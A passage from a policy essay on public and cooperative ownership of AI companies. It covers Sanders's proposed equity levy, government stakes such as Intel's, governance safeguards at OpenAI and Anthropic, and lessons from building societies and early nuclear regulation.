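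Some staff have since put caution ahead of their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back shares after journalists exposed it, and he kept his. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about risks. In February 2026, hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

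Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares, and most of the people who took larger risks acted alone or had already left. But in 2023 almost the whole staff acted together, and the result protected the value of their shares. If workers governed a lab by majority vote, they might therefore overrule its most cautious members. The lab could at least let those members speak freely by guaranteeing that nobody loses shares for criticising the firm.

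### The people left out

Worker ownership divides AI profits among very few people. If a lab with 5,000 employees made $10 billion a year in profit and gave it all to them, each would receive $2 million. The same sum would give every American about $29. The translators, illustrators and call-centre workers whom AI replaces do not work for AI labs. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI replaces most labour, governments would need policies such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income. Shares owned by all citizens would be another way to get money to displaced workers.

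Membership is uneven even within cooperatives. Scholz and Tortorici cite a 2022 study of American worker cooperatives which found that white men held a disproportionate share of the capital and leadership positions, partly because of high joining costs.

Displaced workers might gain more from owning the firms that use AI than from a cooperative lab. Suppose a call-centre cooperative adopts a system that does 40% of its members' work. If clients keep paying the same, members can cut their week from 40 hours to 24 and lose only enough pay to cover the cost of the system. If competing call centres use the same system to cut their prices by 40%, the members would have to accept lower pay to keep all their jobs, as plywood workers did when prices fell.

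## Taking public shares in AI companies

A public fund could hold AI shares for every citizen, including the people whose jobs AI replaces. The government can buy the shares, accept them as a gift, take them in exchange for grants or collect them as a tax. These methods differ in how much the public pays and how much control it gets.

### Buying shares

Many people already own a little of the AI industry through public funds. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global holds just over 1% of Nvidia, along with small stakes in thousands of other companies. Public pension funds own AI shares too, but a retired teacher usually receives a fixed pension, so good returns mostly reduce what current teachers and the state have to pay in.

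Some public funds bought into AI labs before ordinary investors could. In September 2025, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Its value had grown more than ninefold, but the early investors' stakes grew by less because Anthropic had issued more shares. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Citizens of Qatar and Abu Dhabi have little say over how their rulers use the gains.

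The British government has promised up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which can invest in British AI companies. That would buy about 0.04% of a company worth $1.75 trillion, so the unit can get meaningful stakes only in much smaller firms.

At Senator Sanders's estimate of the American AI industry's value, buying half of it would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the US federal government spends in a year. Schena (2026) describes a sovereign wealth fund as a way to invest surplus state revenue, but the United States has a large deficit and would have to borrow. If it borrowed $100 billion at 4% and the shares returned 8%, the public would gain $4 billion a year. If the shares fell by 30%, the public would lose $34 billion that year, including interest. In the Kent Clark Center's *Sovereign Wealth Funds*, a survey of economists, John Campbell of Harvard argues that American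 companies have no shortage of capital and that the government should pay down its debt instead.

### Donated shares

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The fund would invest in AI and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas in the plan "intentionally early and exploratory".

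On 5 June, President Trump said AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports industry estimates that each company would give 1% to 5% of its shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching government ownership to officials since early 2025. By July he was suggesting that every leading AI company give 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic was not discussing a donation with the administration in June.

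A gift of shares would cost taxpayers nothing, though Congress would probably have to authorise the government to hold them. At OpenAI's June valuation of more than $850 billion, 5% was worth about $42.5 billion. The company might get a good deal. Nolan points out that a small donation earns a lot of political goodwill while the public worries about jobs. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

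A donor can also choose which rights to give away. Shares without votes, like Alphabet's Class C stock, would give the public income but leave control with those who already had it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Nolan that nobody had settled whether the fund would vote its shares or who would sit on its board.

### Swapping grants for shares

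In August 2025 the Trump administration converted roughly $11 billion in grants and subsidies for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of almost 10% in the company, according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it gained a financial interest in the company but very little control.

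Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the CHIPS programme under President Biden, objected that the swap could put Intel at a disadvantage against rivals whose governments fund them without asking for shares. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, thinks some criticisms of the deal are exaggerated. The chip market was never free, because Taiwan's government has supported the leading manufacturer, TSMC, since its creation.

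Swaps work best with companies that need public money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in Nvidia in August 2025 because he didn't think the company needed financial support. Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* reports that the government later arranged to take a 25% cut of Nvidia's chip sales to China. A cut of sales brings in cash immediately and doesn't depend on the share price, but it gives the public no lasting claim on the company.

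### The Sanders levy

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash, and it covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts income from AI data centres, chips and other equipment, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The tax would therefore reach Nvidia and the big cloud companies as well as the AI labs.

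A fund that takes newly created shares can end up with less than it seems to. If a company with 100 shares created 50 more and gave them to the fund, the fund would own 50 of 150, or a third. The bill avoids this by requiring the Treasury to hold "50 percent of all outstanding equity interests" immediately after the company pays. To leave the fund with a fraction f of a company that has N shares, the company must create

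N × f / (1 − f)

new shares. With f at one half, that is N, so the company creates 100 new shares and the fund owns 100 of 200. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, from a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, reaches the same result. A founder who had 10 of the 100 shares would still have 10 but would own 5% of the company instead of 10%. For a company that underpaid, the bill raises f to 60%, so it would owe 150 new shares.

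The fund would get the same mix of share classes as existing investors. At Alphabet, the levy would give the fund half the votes and cut the two founders' voting power from just over half to about 26%.

Companies that combine AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, and no company with a non-AI business could own the AI part. Alphabet would have to split Google DeepMind and its AI data centres from its search engine, and Microsoft's software business could not keep its stake in OpenAI. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after settling with the US government in January 1982. A separated AI business would also lose the advertising or software profits that now pay for its chips.

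### Who would cast the votes

Sanders wants the fund to have power as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he says the government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens and push for ones that help them.

A seven-member commission would cast the votes. The president would appoint the members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them. At most four could belong to the same party. One member would represent labour, one would represent public safety or national security, and the others would need experience in fund management, AI or privacy. Members could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial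 solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

Half the votes may give the fund more than a veto, because many shareholders never vote. If the fund cast all its votes and 80% of the other shares voted against it, the fund would win by 50 to 40. In many companies it could then choose the whole board, although Sanders describes equal representation.

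The commission would have less power over the industry as a whole, because it would be barred from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, since the fund's representatives on every board would have the same goals. But if the commission obeyed it, it could hardly vote for all the leading labs to slow down together, even though Sanders says the public needs the ability to slow AI down.

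### What each person would receive

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office estimates that a 5% annual payout would provide more than $1,000 per person. The table compares this with payouts from smaller holdings, using the same 5% rate and a population of 340 million.

| Public holding | Value | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
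| All federal stakes in July 2026 | $26.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $4 |
| 5% of one company worth $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 5% of every company the Sanders bill covers | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| Half of every company the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

A donation from one company would therefore give each recipient barely enough to buy lunch. The Sanders figure is large enough to matter to a poor family, but it assumes that AI shares keep their value after the government takes half the votes. If the shares lost 30% of their value, the payment would be about $720.

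Raising cash is the harder problem. Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a fund that wants money has to sell shares. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce a 50% stake to 30% in ten years. The bill says that payouts need not force the fund to sell anything, but it doesn't say where else the money would come from. The commission could press companies to pay dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay out $700 billion, because half would go to private shareholders. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

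Many labs have no profits to pay out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, cites internal OpenAI documents that project total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029. Congress would also have to approve each year's payout, and could instead spend all the money on health care or housing.

### Norway and Alaska

Sanders cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as models. Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for every Norwegian. The government uses roughly 3% of the fund's value each year to help pay for public services, and the fund makes no direct payments to individuals.

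Alaska's fund pays people directly. According to the bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund at more than $89 billion, and 5% of that is about $4.5 billion. Paying $1,000 to each of the state's 740,000 or so residents takes about a sixth of that $4.5 billion, and most of the rest helps fund the state government. If Congress divided the AI payout in the same way, each American would receive about $170 a year.

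Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds are not precedents, because they invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares in private companies (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Sanders replies that AI also depends on a public resource, the accumulated knowledge and creativity of humanity. The comparison with oil is imperfect, because copying a book does not use it up.

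Norway's history gives Sanders some support. It introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after companies had found oil and begun to invest, and the total rate on those profits later reached 78%. Companies kept drilling because they couldn't move the oil out of Norway's part of the North Sea. But an AI lab can move its most valuable assets, which are its staff, weights and chips.

Norway's fund invests only abroad, partly so that the country depends less on oil, whereas an American AI fund would hold shares in a single domestic industry. Those shares might help workers displaced by AI, because they should rise in value if AI takes over more work. But competition could pass most of the gains to customers. If good open-weight models kept prices low, people might lose their jobs to AI while the fund's shares were worth little.

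### Investment and relocation

Opponents expect investors to put less money into AI if the government can take half of a successful company. Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, and taxing existing shares once does not undo past investment. But the bill would also require companies to match every later share issue with new shares for the fund.

If a company worth $100 billion, already half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors, it must give the fund as many new shares as it sells. The fund still owns half of the company, which is now worth $110 billion, so its stake grows from $50 billion to $55 billion without any payment. The earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The fund would gain half the value of all new investment, a serious burden on an industry that raises tens of billions at a time. Share awards to employees would trigger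 the same tax. Companies could borrow instead, though young ones might struggle to. Congress could fix most of this by taxing only existing shares and letting later issues dilute the fund like any other shareholder.

The Center Square reports that some analysts predict companies would leave the country. A company could not escape the bill just by changing the address of its head office. It would usually still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a quarter of its staff stayed. A company could escape by moving a substantial part of its business to its new home country. New companies could also start in London or Toronto, and the United States would find it hard to collect shares from a firm that had never been American.

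### Legal challenges and falling prices

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists property rights among the main objections. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Supporters of Sanders's bill can answer that it is a tax, and taxes don't require compensation. But the Constitution also requires "direct" taxes, except income taxes, to be divided among the states in proportion to their populations. The bill describes its levy as an excise tax on AI activity, which would avoid this rule if the courts accepted the label. Opponents could argue that it is a tax on property, because the amount depends on how many shares a company has and not on what it does. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on shareholders in foreign companies but decided the case on narrow grounds,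 so a long legal fight seems likely.

Sanders's office says that if AI shares fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. That is true in that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but families and public services would lose income they had come to rely on. The bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over that year. If the value fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and stayed there, the payout would fall from $350 billion to $175 billion by the next full year. With a five-year average, closer to what Alaska uses, the payout would fall to $315 billion at first and take five years to halve.

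The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. A future Congress could still rescue one with other money, and lawmakers whose voters received AI dividends would have an extra reason to do so.

### A government that profits from AI

A public stake could give the government a reason to protect the companies it part-owns. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports many of Sanders's goals but raises the concern that ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits and valuations. DeHaven thinks the government cannot neutrally regulate companies it owns, since it "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

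The bill builds on work by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who see an advantage in the state having the same interest as investors. A company can now report large profits to shareholders and small ones to the tax office, but it could not do so if the government were also a shareholder. They also expect a law passed by Congress to be more transparent than deals negotiated by the administration, and to include rules on conflicts of interest.

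Avi-Yonah warns that voters might blame the government if a part-public AI company caused a disaster, even though shareholders are rarely liable for harm that a company causes. Avi-Yonah supports public control but thinks revenue is the wrong reason for it. Avi-Yonah prefers a "golden share", which gives a government special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions, without a large financial stake. The United States obtained one in US Steel in 2025. If AI became dangerous enough, Avi-Yonah would regulate the companies like public utilities.

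A government that mainly wants revenue could raise corporation tax. The economist Dean Baker has pointed out that a 21% tax on profits already makes the government something like a 21% partner. A 5% stake gives the public a claim on 5% of after-tax profit, or about 4% of pre-tax profit, so raising the rate on AI companies from 21% to 25% would be worth roughly the same. Matching the Sanders levy would take a rate of about 60%. The tax would bring in cash without the government having to sell shares or choose directors, but only once companies made taxable profits, whereas shares would also capture the value that investors expect from future profits.

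### What the public thinks

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults from 18 to 29 June 2026. It found that 69% supported a law requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the public. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans.

Verasight gave some respondents a version of the question that named Sanders. It said he had proposed a law requiring AI companies to hand half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether people supported or opposed it. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes this version. Of the respondents who saw it, 64% supported the proposal. If Verasight divided the sample evenly, the five-point difference between the two versions is within the margin of error.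 Among Republicans, however, support fell to 48%.

The wording made the idea attractive, because it described the fund as owned by the public and left out any costs. When the Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in February 2025 about a sovereign wealth fund owned by the federal government, only 36% were in favour, 37% were opposed and 27% were not sure. Voters might have changed their minds over the next 16 months as AI grew more powerful, but "owned by the American public" also sounds better than "owned by the federal government". In the 2025 survey, 10% of voters could correctly say what a sovereign wealth fund was.

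Regulation is more popular than ownership. In the Verasight survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The federal government has bought or negotiated stakes in companies much faster than Congress has acted. In early June 2026 the Cato Institute counted about 20 companies in which the administration held a stake. By July there were 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). By 1 December the administration held stakes in 41 companies, including Intel and mining and quantum computing firms (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). DeHaven notes that no formal federal fund exists to hold these stakes and that a president cannot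 create one by executive order.

The administration is now considering a stake in Nvidia, despite what Bessent said in 2025. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* reports that Trump had not yet raised the idea with the company and that nobody had disclosed a size, price or date. Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, so even a 1% stake would cost $50 billion, almost twice the value of all the federal deals in July.

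| Route | Example | What the public pays | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | UK Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Depends on each deal | Running |
| Purchase | US stake in Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown | Under discussion |
| Gift | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Nothing | Undecided | Proposal only |
| Swap | Intel | About $11 billion in grants and subsidies | Almost 10%, mostly cast with the board | Completed in 2025 |
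| Levy | Sanders bill | Nothing | Half | Not passed |

When Sanders published the bill, Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.

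## Keeping control with the owners over time

A public fund with half the votes at an AI company could still lose its influence years later, and so can a cooperative or a trust. Members may stop voting, or managers may start choosing their own supervisors. A buyer can make an offer that members find hard to refuse, or a government may decide that it has a better use for the organisation.

| How owners lose control | Early sign |
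|---|---|
| Members stop voting | Attendance falls as membership grows, and nobody contests board elections |
| Managers take over | Managers pick the board's candidates, or supervisors leave for jobs at the firm |
| Members sell the organisation | Reserves far exceed what members paid in, and strangers join in the hope of a payout |
| A government takes over | Ministers replace independent directors or attach new conditions to the budget |

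READ-COOP shows the first sign, since attendance at its annual meeting fell from 62% to 29% in five years. If everyone at the 2025 meeting had one vote, a majority of 38 people could have decided for all 255 members.

### The sale of the building societies

British building societies belong to their savers and borrowers, and lend the savers' money as mortgages. The Building Societies Act of 1986 let these members vote to turn their society into a company owned by shareholders, a change called demutualisation. Abbey National converted in 1989. By the end of 2000, ten societies, including Halifax, the largest, had listed on the stock market or joined a bank.

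Members received free shares or cash. The smallest allocation at Halifax was worth about £1,500 on the first day of trading in 1997. The new banks could also raise money from investors and enter businesses that were closed to building societies.

Future customers paid for these gains. Suppose a society with a million members has built up reserves for a century and would sell for £1.5 billion, or £1,500 per member. If mutual ownership saves each member £75 a year through better interest rates, anyone who expects to leave within 20 years gains more from a sale. People who would have joined later lose the better rates and have no vote on the sale.

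None of the ten building societies that converted into banks is still independent. After Northern Rock converted, it raised most of its money from financial markets, and the government had to nationalise it in 2008 when it could no longer borrow enough from them. The law requires a building society to raise at least half its funds from members, which would have limited the danger had Northern Rock remained one. But mutual ownership doesn't guarantee safety. Dunfermline, which never converted, collapsed in 2009 after making bad property loans.

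Stricter voting rules would probably not have stopped Halifax from converting, because more than 95% of the members who voted were in favour. A rule that sent the reserves to charity or to another mutual would have removed the reason to vote yes. Nationwide adopted a version of this in 1997, when it made new members sign over any future windfall to charity. Its members narrowly rejected conversion the following year.

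### Why the banks gave up Visa

The banks that bought the Visa network from Bank of America ran it as an association for decades. Together they set the fee that a shop's bank pays the cardholder's bank on each purchase, and retailers sued them for fixing prices. In 2007 the banks merged most of the association into a company with a more independent board. They took it public in March 2008, in what was then the largest American IPO, and set aside $3 billion of the proceeds for lawsuits.

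The banks gained cash, valuable shares and some protection from the legal risk, but they lost a network they could run for their own benefit. In its 2024 financial year, Visa earned $19.7 billion in profit on $35.9 billion in revenue, and much of that revenue came from banks. European banks had kept their part of the network as a separate member-owned association, but they sold it to Visa in 2016 for about €18 billion.

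Only an outsider with a veto could have stopped these sales, because the banks wrote the association's rules and could change them. It isn't obvious that anyone should have stopped them, since retailers, who had the strongest complaint about the old arrangement, were never members.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first backers. The nonprofit controlled the company and would receive everything above the caps. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect charitable assets.

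The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion and the company became worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake, plus the value of any extra shares.

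The foundation kept a larger share of control than of income. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety and security matters the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. This control was weakened because, at the start, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board and so supervised themselves. The agreement with Delaware required a second foundation director who was not on the company's board within a year, but that still left most of them on both boards.

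### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns no economic stake in the company, a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trust as an independent group of "financially disinterested trustees". In 2023 the trust could choose only one of five directors, but that number was due to rise in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

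The listing in November 2026 left the trust's four seats alone and changed who fills the other three.

| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | – |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | – |
| Founders and Class A shareholders together | – | 3 |

The seven founders control the last group through a company that holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. Public investors hold Class A shares, which split the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The listing therefore strengthened the founders more than the trust. A sale of the company would still normally need approval from both the founders and the board, where the trust picks the majority.

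That makes a sale much harder than it was at Halifax. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the risk to the Associated Press (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, republished by ABC News, 2026). Musk offered so much that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose against profit and could more easily turn down such an offer.

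Managers could still gain influence over the trust. Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives management a chance to object. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions, but other trustees may now wonder whether they will be offered one.

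The trust can also lose its majority by being slow to fill a vacant seat. After one of its directors resigned in May 2026, it held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October.

The public is supposed to benefit from Anthropic's trust but cannot elect or remove the trustees, and for most of the trust's history it could not check the rules either. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust could block major decisions under provisions that Anthropic had not disclosed, two weeks after loops noted that the trust agreement was still private. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its power depends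 on whether its directors are willing to oppose the founders.

### When a government takes control

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, which it had released three days earlier. According to Graze, the company behind the co/core computing cooperative, Anthropic had no clean way to block only foreigners, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates their return to 1 July.

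Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes did not protect it from export controls, and cooperative ownership would not have either, because the controls apply whoever owns the model. Graze concludes that people should share computers that no single institution can switch off. Its own cooperative runs only open models, and it warns users not to trust the system with confidential work.

Foreign governments would have less power over a state-owned lab, at least while the chips it already owns keep working. But its own government would have more, and could change the lab's plans without a formal order by replacing directors or cutting the budget. California's CalCompute has no state money because lawmakers left it out of one budget. A private company can refuse a government's request, as Anthropic did when the American military wanted to use its models for mass surveillance. Managers appointed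 by a minister are less likely to refuse, and outsiders may never learn of the request.

Joint ownership by several countries would help, since no government could give orders alone. A country could also reduce the risk by keeping its shares away from the ministries that buy and regulate AI. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a separate fund with capped or suspended votes and, if it has board seats, independent directors. Sanders wants a fund that can use its votes to block a dangerous launch, which this one could not do.

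Legal separation also has to cover a fund's income. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of its oil fund, but in 2016 the governor cut that year's payments to residents by about half to save money. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the payments needed the legislature's approval each year.

### What the safeguards cost

An asset lock is a legal rule that stops members or managers from selling an organisation's assets for private gain. Britain's community interest companies have had one since 2005. They can transfer assets only at full value or to another body with a similar lock, and can pay out at most 35% of the profits available for dividends. These limits make it harder to raise capital, because investors who cannot share fully in a firm's growth have little reason to take a large risk on it. Transkribus could accept that limit, but a frontier lab that needs billions of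 dollars a year probably could not.

A lock on model weights also protects an asset that may lose most of its value within two years. Managers could obey the lock and still license everything useful to a company that then hires the staff. In 2024, Microsoft reportedly paid the start-up Inflection AI about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its employees. A lock for an AI cooperative should therefore cover its training data and ban exclusive licences.

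Supermajority votes make a sale harder, but the turnout rule matters as much as the percentage. Under the original rules, a building society could convert to a new company if a fifth of its savers voted and three-quarters of those voters agreed, so 15% of savers were enough. A majority of the borrowers who voted also had to agree. When the government raised the required turnout to half, the minimum rose to 37.5% of savers. High thresholds can also block good changes. An older version of *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* included a threshold of 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own. If a similar threshold applied to the trust today, public shareholders could never change the trust without the founders, even if the trustees were failing.

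Giving board seats to several groups stops any one of them from selling the firm alone. Suppose a public AI service has three directors from its users, two from its staff and two from the government. No group has a majority, but users and staff could agree to sell and split the proceeds, so the service also needs an asset lock. Mixed boards are slower, and Hansmann found disagreement among owners to be one of the main costs of ownership. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Shared Code* (2025) summarises a proposal to give users and developers a say at several levels of an AI company and to have outside bodies protect its values. Anthropic gives its employees a special class of shares that lets them vote on only a few matters.

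Fixed terms make it harder for managers to build a lasting alliance with their supervisors. Anthropic's arrangement is nearly the opposite, because its trustees serve one-year terms that their colleagues can renew without limit. The other trustees can drop a colleague who annoys them within a year or keep a popular one for decades. A single six-year term would give trustees more independence, but the trust would regularly lose people who understand the company. Terms can also protect a board from a takeover. Once the founders' share expires, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of them, and bad directors would be equally hard to remove.

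Some shares carry only a veto. When the news agency Reuters, which newspapers had owned together, listed on the stock market in 1984, it gave a group of trustees a "founders share" that let them block a takeover. In 2008 the trustees chose to let the Thomson family take control, after it promised to respect Reuters' principles of independence. Investors give up little by accepting a veto, but it works only if its holders are willing to use it, and it cannot make a company do anything, such as spend more on safety tests.

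Courts can enforce all these rules if somebody has the right to sue. Attorneys general could defend OpenAI's mission because a charity owned the assets. At Anthropic, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public cannot. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue over its public purpose if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Widening that right would help the people the mission is meant to serve, but opponents of any decision could use lawsuits to delay it. Courts are also slow. Anthropic's models were back after 19 days, long before a court would normally have made a final ruling on the order.

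## Holding a collectively owned developer to safety rules

Owners who keep control of an AI developer also have to use that control carefully. Supporters of collective ownership expect collective owners to do so because no shareholder would press for an early launch. The history of nuclear power and the AI labs' own pauses in 2026 only partly support that argument.

### Who bears the harm

If O'Neill and colleagues are right about the profit motive, a lab without investors has less reason to hurry. It could miss a deadline without its share price falling, and its owners could vote to stop a project that frightened them. The owners might also have to live with the consequences of an accident, whereas shareholders can lose only what they invested.

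Suppose a lab would gain $2 billion by launching a model instead of testing it for another three months. Launching early adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost the world $1 trillion, so it increases expected harm by $10 billion. The table shows what different owners would do if they counted only their own losses.

| Owner | Expected loss to the owners | Choice |
|---|---|---|
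| Investors in a company worth $100 billion | $1 billion | Launch |
| A cooperative whose members suffer 2% of the harm | $0.2 billion | Launch |
| A state whose citizens suffer 40% of the harm | $4 billion | Wait |
| An alliance whose citizens suffer 80% of the harm | $8 billion | Wait |

The cooperative has no interest in profit but launches the service anyway because its members want it and strangers would suffer most of the harm. Owners have a stronger reason to be careful when they include most of the people at risk, which favours states and alliances over cooperatives.

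Competition can lead even a state to launch a model sooner. If a foreign lab is about to launch a similar model, waiting might cut the chance of an accident by only a fifth of a percentage point. Waiting would then spare citizens $0.8 billion in expected harm but cost the state $2 billion, so the state would launch too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same logic to private labs, which might all be better off slowing down together even though each would lose by slowing down alone.

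### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) controlled almost all of the country's atomic technology from 1946. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these jobs were incompatible within one agency. They were historians at the agency that later took over the safety work, so they have some reason to favour separating the jobs, but they also describe the AEC's early rules as careful.

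The government was in more of a hurry to build reactors than the companies were. In 1953 commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win. Utilities hesitated because reactors cost more than coal or oil plants and an accident could ruin them. General Electric threatened to stop work on one reactor unless the government provided insurance. In 1957, to speed up construction, Congress agreed to cover $500 million of damage from an accident, on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered. This removed much of the fear of losses that had made investors cautious.

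In 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there safely. Before the AEC had decided on the application, its chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, provided the company settled the safety questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though very little radiation escaped.

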